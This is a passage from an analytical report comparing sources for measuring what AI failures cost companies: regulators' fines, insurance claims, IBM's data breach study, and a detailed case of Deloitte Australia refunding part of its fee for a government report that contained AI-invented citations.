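The list doesn't cover lawsuits against companies for harm caused by their AI. Air Canada's case, for example, would not qualify because nobody submitted invented material to the tribunal. A count of such lawsuits would be far more useful to a company assessing its legal risk, but someone would have to read each case to decide whether AI caused the harm, and many disputes settle before a court explains what went wrong.

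Fines are hard to add up because regulators impose them under many different laws. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million under privacy law after investigating ChatGPT. The SEC has fined companies for misleading investors about their AI, which is securities fraud regardless of the product. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds and obtained $8.2 billion, but these totals don't separate out AI cases. Fines can also be reduced or overturned on appeal.

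Some of the most expensive penalties may be orders to delete AI models rather than fines. In 2021, US regulators accused the company behind a photo app of misleading users about facial recognition and made the company delete the models it had developed with their pictures. A company that has spent years on a model could lose much more from such an order than from a fine, but a table of fines would not include that loss.

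Insurance claims could be better evidence of what AI failures cost, because an insurer examines a loss before paying for it. But a claim may be made under a policy for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or directors' liability, without any label saying that AI was involved. If insurers excluded AI errors from ordinary policies, the number of claims would also fall, even if companies were losing more money. Gallagher's survey of insurance professionals can't replace a count of claims.

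### IBM's study of data breaches

Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research company, studies what data breaches cost, with IBM as the sponsor. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The researchers interviewed people about the breaches in 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

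IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, mostly to impersonate people with fake audio or video or to produce harmful software. That share rose 56% in a year, from about 16% to 25%. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The overall average was 12% higher than the year before and the highest in the study's history.

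Everyone in the study could describe a particular event, so their answers are more reliable than a general estimate of what AI risks have cost a company. But the results are self-reported, and IBM sells security software. A victim may also find it hard to tell whether a criminal used a language model to write a convincing email.

The study covered only organisations that had a breach, so it can't show how likely a breach is. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. If one company in ten had a breach each year, and the sample were typical, about 2% of all companies would have a breach of that kind each year.

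The extra $1 million for AI-enabled breaches may not be due to AI either. IBM compares them with the average for all breaches, which presumably includes accidents such as an employee sending a file to the wrong address. A comparison with other malicious breaches would be fairer. Criminals may also save their most elaborate methods for rich targets, where any successful attack would be expensive. The meaning of the $6 million figure is also unclear, because IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure as the average cost of a "model inversion attack", in which someone uses a model's answers to reconstruct the private data behind it.

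The study covers companies' own use of AI mainly as "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43% of security incidents involved shadow AI, more than double the previous year's share, and that over two thirds of organisations had no process to limit it. The 43% figure does not show how often shadow AI contributed to an incident, because if employees at most companies use unapproved chatbots, many incidents will involve one even where it made no difference.

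IBM's figure of $4.99 million is close to EY's average loss of $4.4 million, but it covers one breach, with or without AI, while EY's covers everything an executive counted as a loss from AI. IBM's figure includes the cost of lost business, which makes the study one of the few to estimate the cost of part of the reputational damage. It doesn't cover a wrong answer, a biased decision or a failed project unless data also leaked.

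In May 2026, Ponemon questioned 456 of the organisations again. IBM reports that 85% planned to spend more on security after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in a cyberattack. In the main study, 64% had planned to spend more because of their recent breach. If both answers are accurate, more organisations planned to raise spending because of possible future attacks than because of a costly breach that had already happened.

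### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm had to repay part of its fee for a report that contained errors made by AI. The case is unusually well documented because Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) released its letters and emails under freedom of information law.

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which includes the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

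On 1 July 2025, three days before Deloitte delivered the final report, a DEWR official sent the firm a list of formatting problems in the footnotes, such as broken links and missing page numbers. Neither side seems to have noticed that some of the cited works did not exist.

A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted DEWR on 22 August. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a law journal article that nobody could find, and gave the wrong title for a real one.

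Five days later, the journalist asked about a more serious error. The report attributed two sentences to a judge in a Federal Court case about welfare debts, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's order. The order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers, and the report misspelled the judge's name. DEWR then went through the references and marked each as accurate or in need of review.

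Deloitte explained the cause of the errors on 2 September in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. But Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. On 8 September, DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes without telling it that AI was the cause. It demanded a refund of the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11, and noted that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

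Deloitte sent corrected documents on 26 September, after a review under its chief risk officer. It corrected the citations and rewrote the summary of the court case, but maintained that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. In an apology letter on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". CFO Dive reports that a DEWR spokesperson confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000, which is about 22% of the contract's value.

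The failure was mainly operational, since the firm's checks should have caught a reference to a book that didn't exist. It was also partly legal, because DEWR argued that the last payment depended on a report of professional quality, though the dispute did not go to court. It also damaged Deloitte's reputation abroad. The US magazine *Fortune* covered the story in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), which converts the fee into US dollars. The ethical question is whether a firm should leave its client to discover how it used AI, especially in a review of a system that can penalise people on welfare.

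Few of the sources would have recorded the case. Deloitte is a private partnership, so it doesn't publish a 10-K. Charlotin's list covers court papers, and the invented quotation appeared in a consultant's report. Records of data leaks and regulators' fines wouldn't include the case either, because no data leaked and the money was a refund to a client. An incident database could include it because journalists wrote about it, and a Deloitte executive could report it in an anonymous survey.

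The refund also understates the total cost. Deloitte paid for an internal review, and its senior staff spent time on meetings and letters. It may also have lost other contracts without learning why. DEWR's staff had to check a long list of references in a report that the department had bought expecting it to be reliable.

The errors became public because the AI tool had invented books by a living scholar in a small field, where a colleague could recognise them as false. If it had given a false page number for a real book, the uncorrected report might still be in use.

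### The sources side by side

The table compares the sources by what they count and what they leave out. The last column gives the risk category for which each source is most useful.

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Category it shows best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive surveys | People who report a worry, a control, an event or a loss | Problems that respondents never heard about or prefer not to mention | Operational |
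| Risk factors in 10-Ks | Listed companies that warn investors about AI | Private companies, and whether the risk has already caused harm | Legal, or reputational in the Conference Board's count |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Harms and near harms in the news, plus hazards in the OECD's case | Failures that companies correct without publicity | Ethical, because they include harm to outsiders |
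| Charlotin's list | Court decisions about material invented by AI | Lawsuits against companies over their AI, and inventions that nobody noticed | Legal |
| Regulators' penalties | Breaches of the law that a regulator has pursued | Harm that is lawful, and cases that regulators never open | Legal |
| Insurance claims | Losses that a policy may cover | Uninsured and excluded losses, and claims without an AI label | Operational and legal |
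| IBM's breach study | Costs at 602 organisations that had a data breach | Organisations without a breach, and AI errors that expose no data | Operational |
| Letters in the Deloitte case | The causes and consequences of one failure | How often such failures happen | All four |
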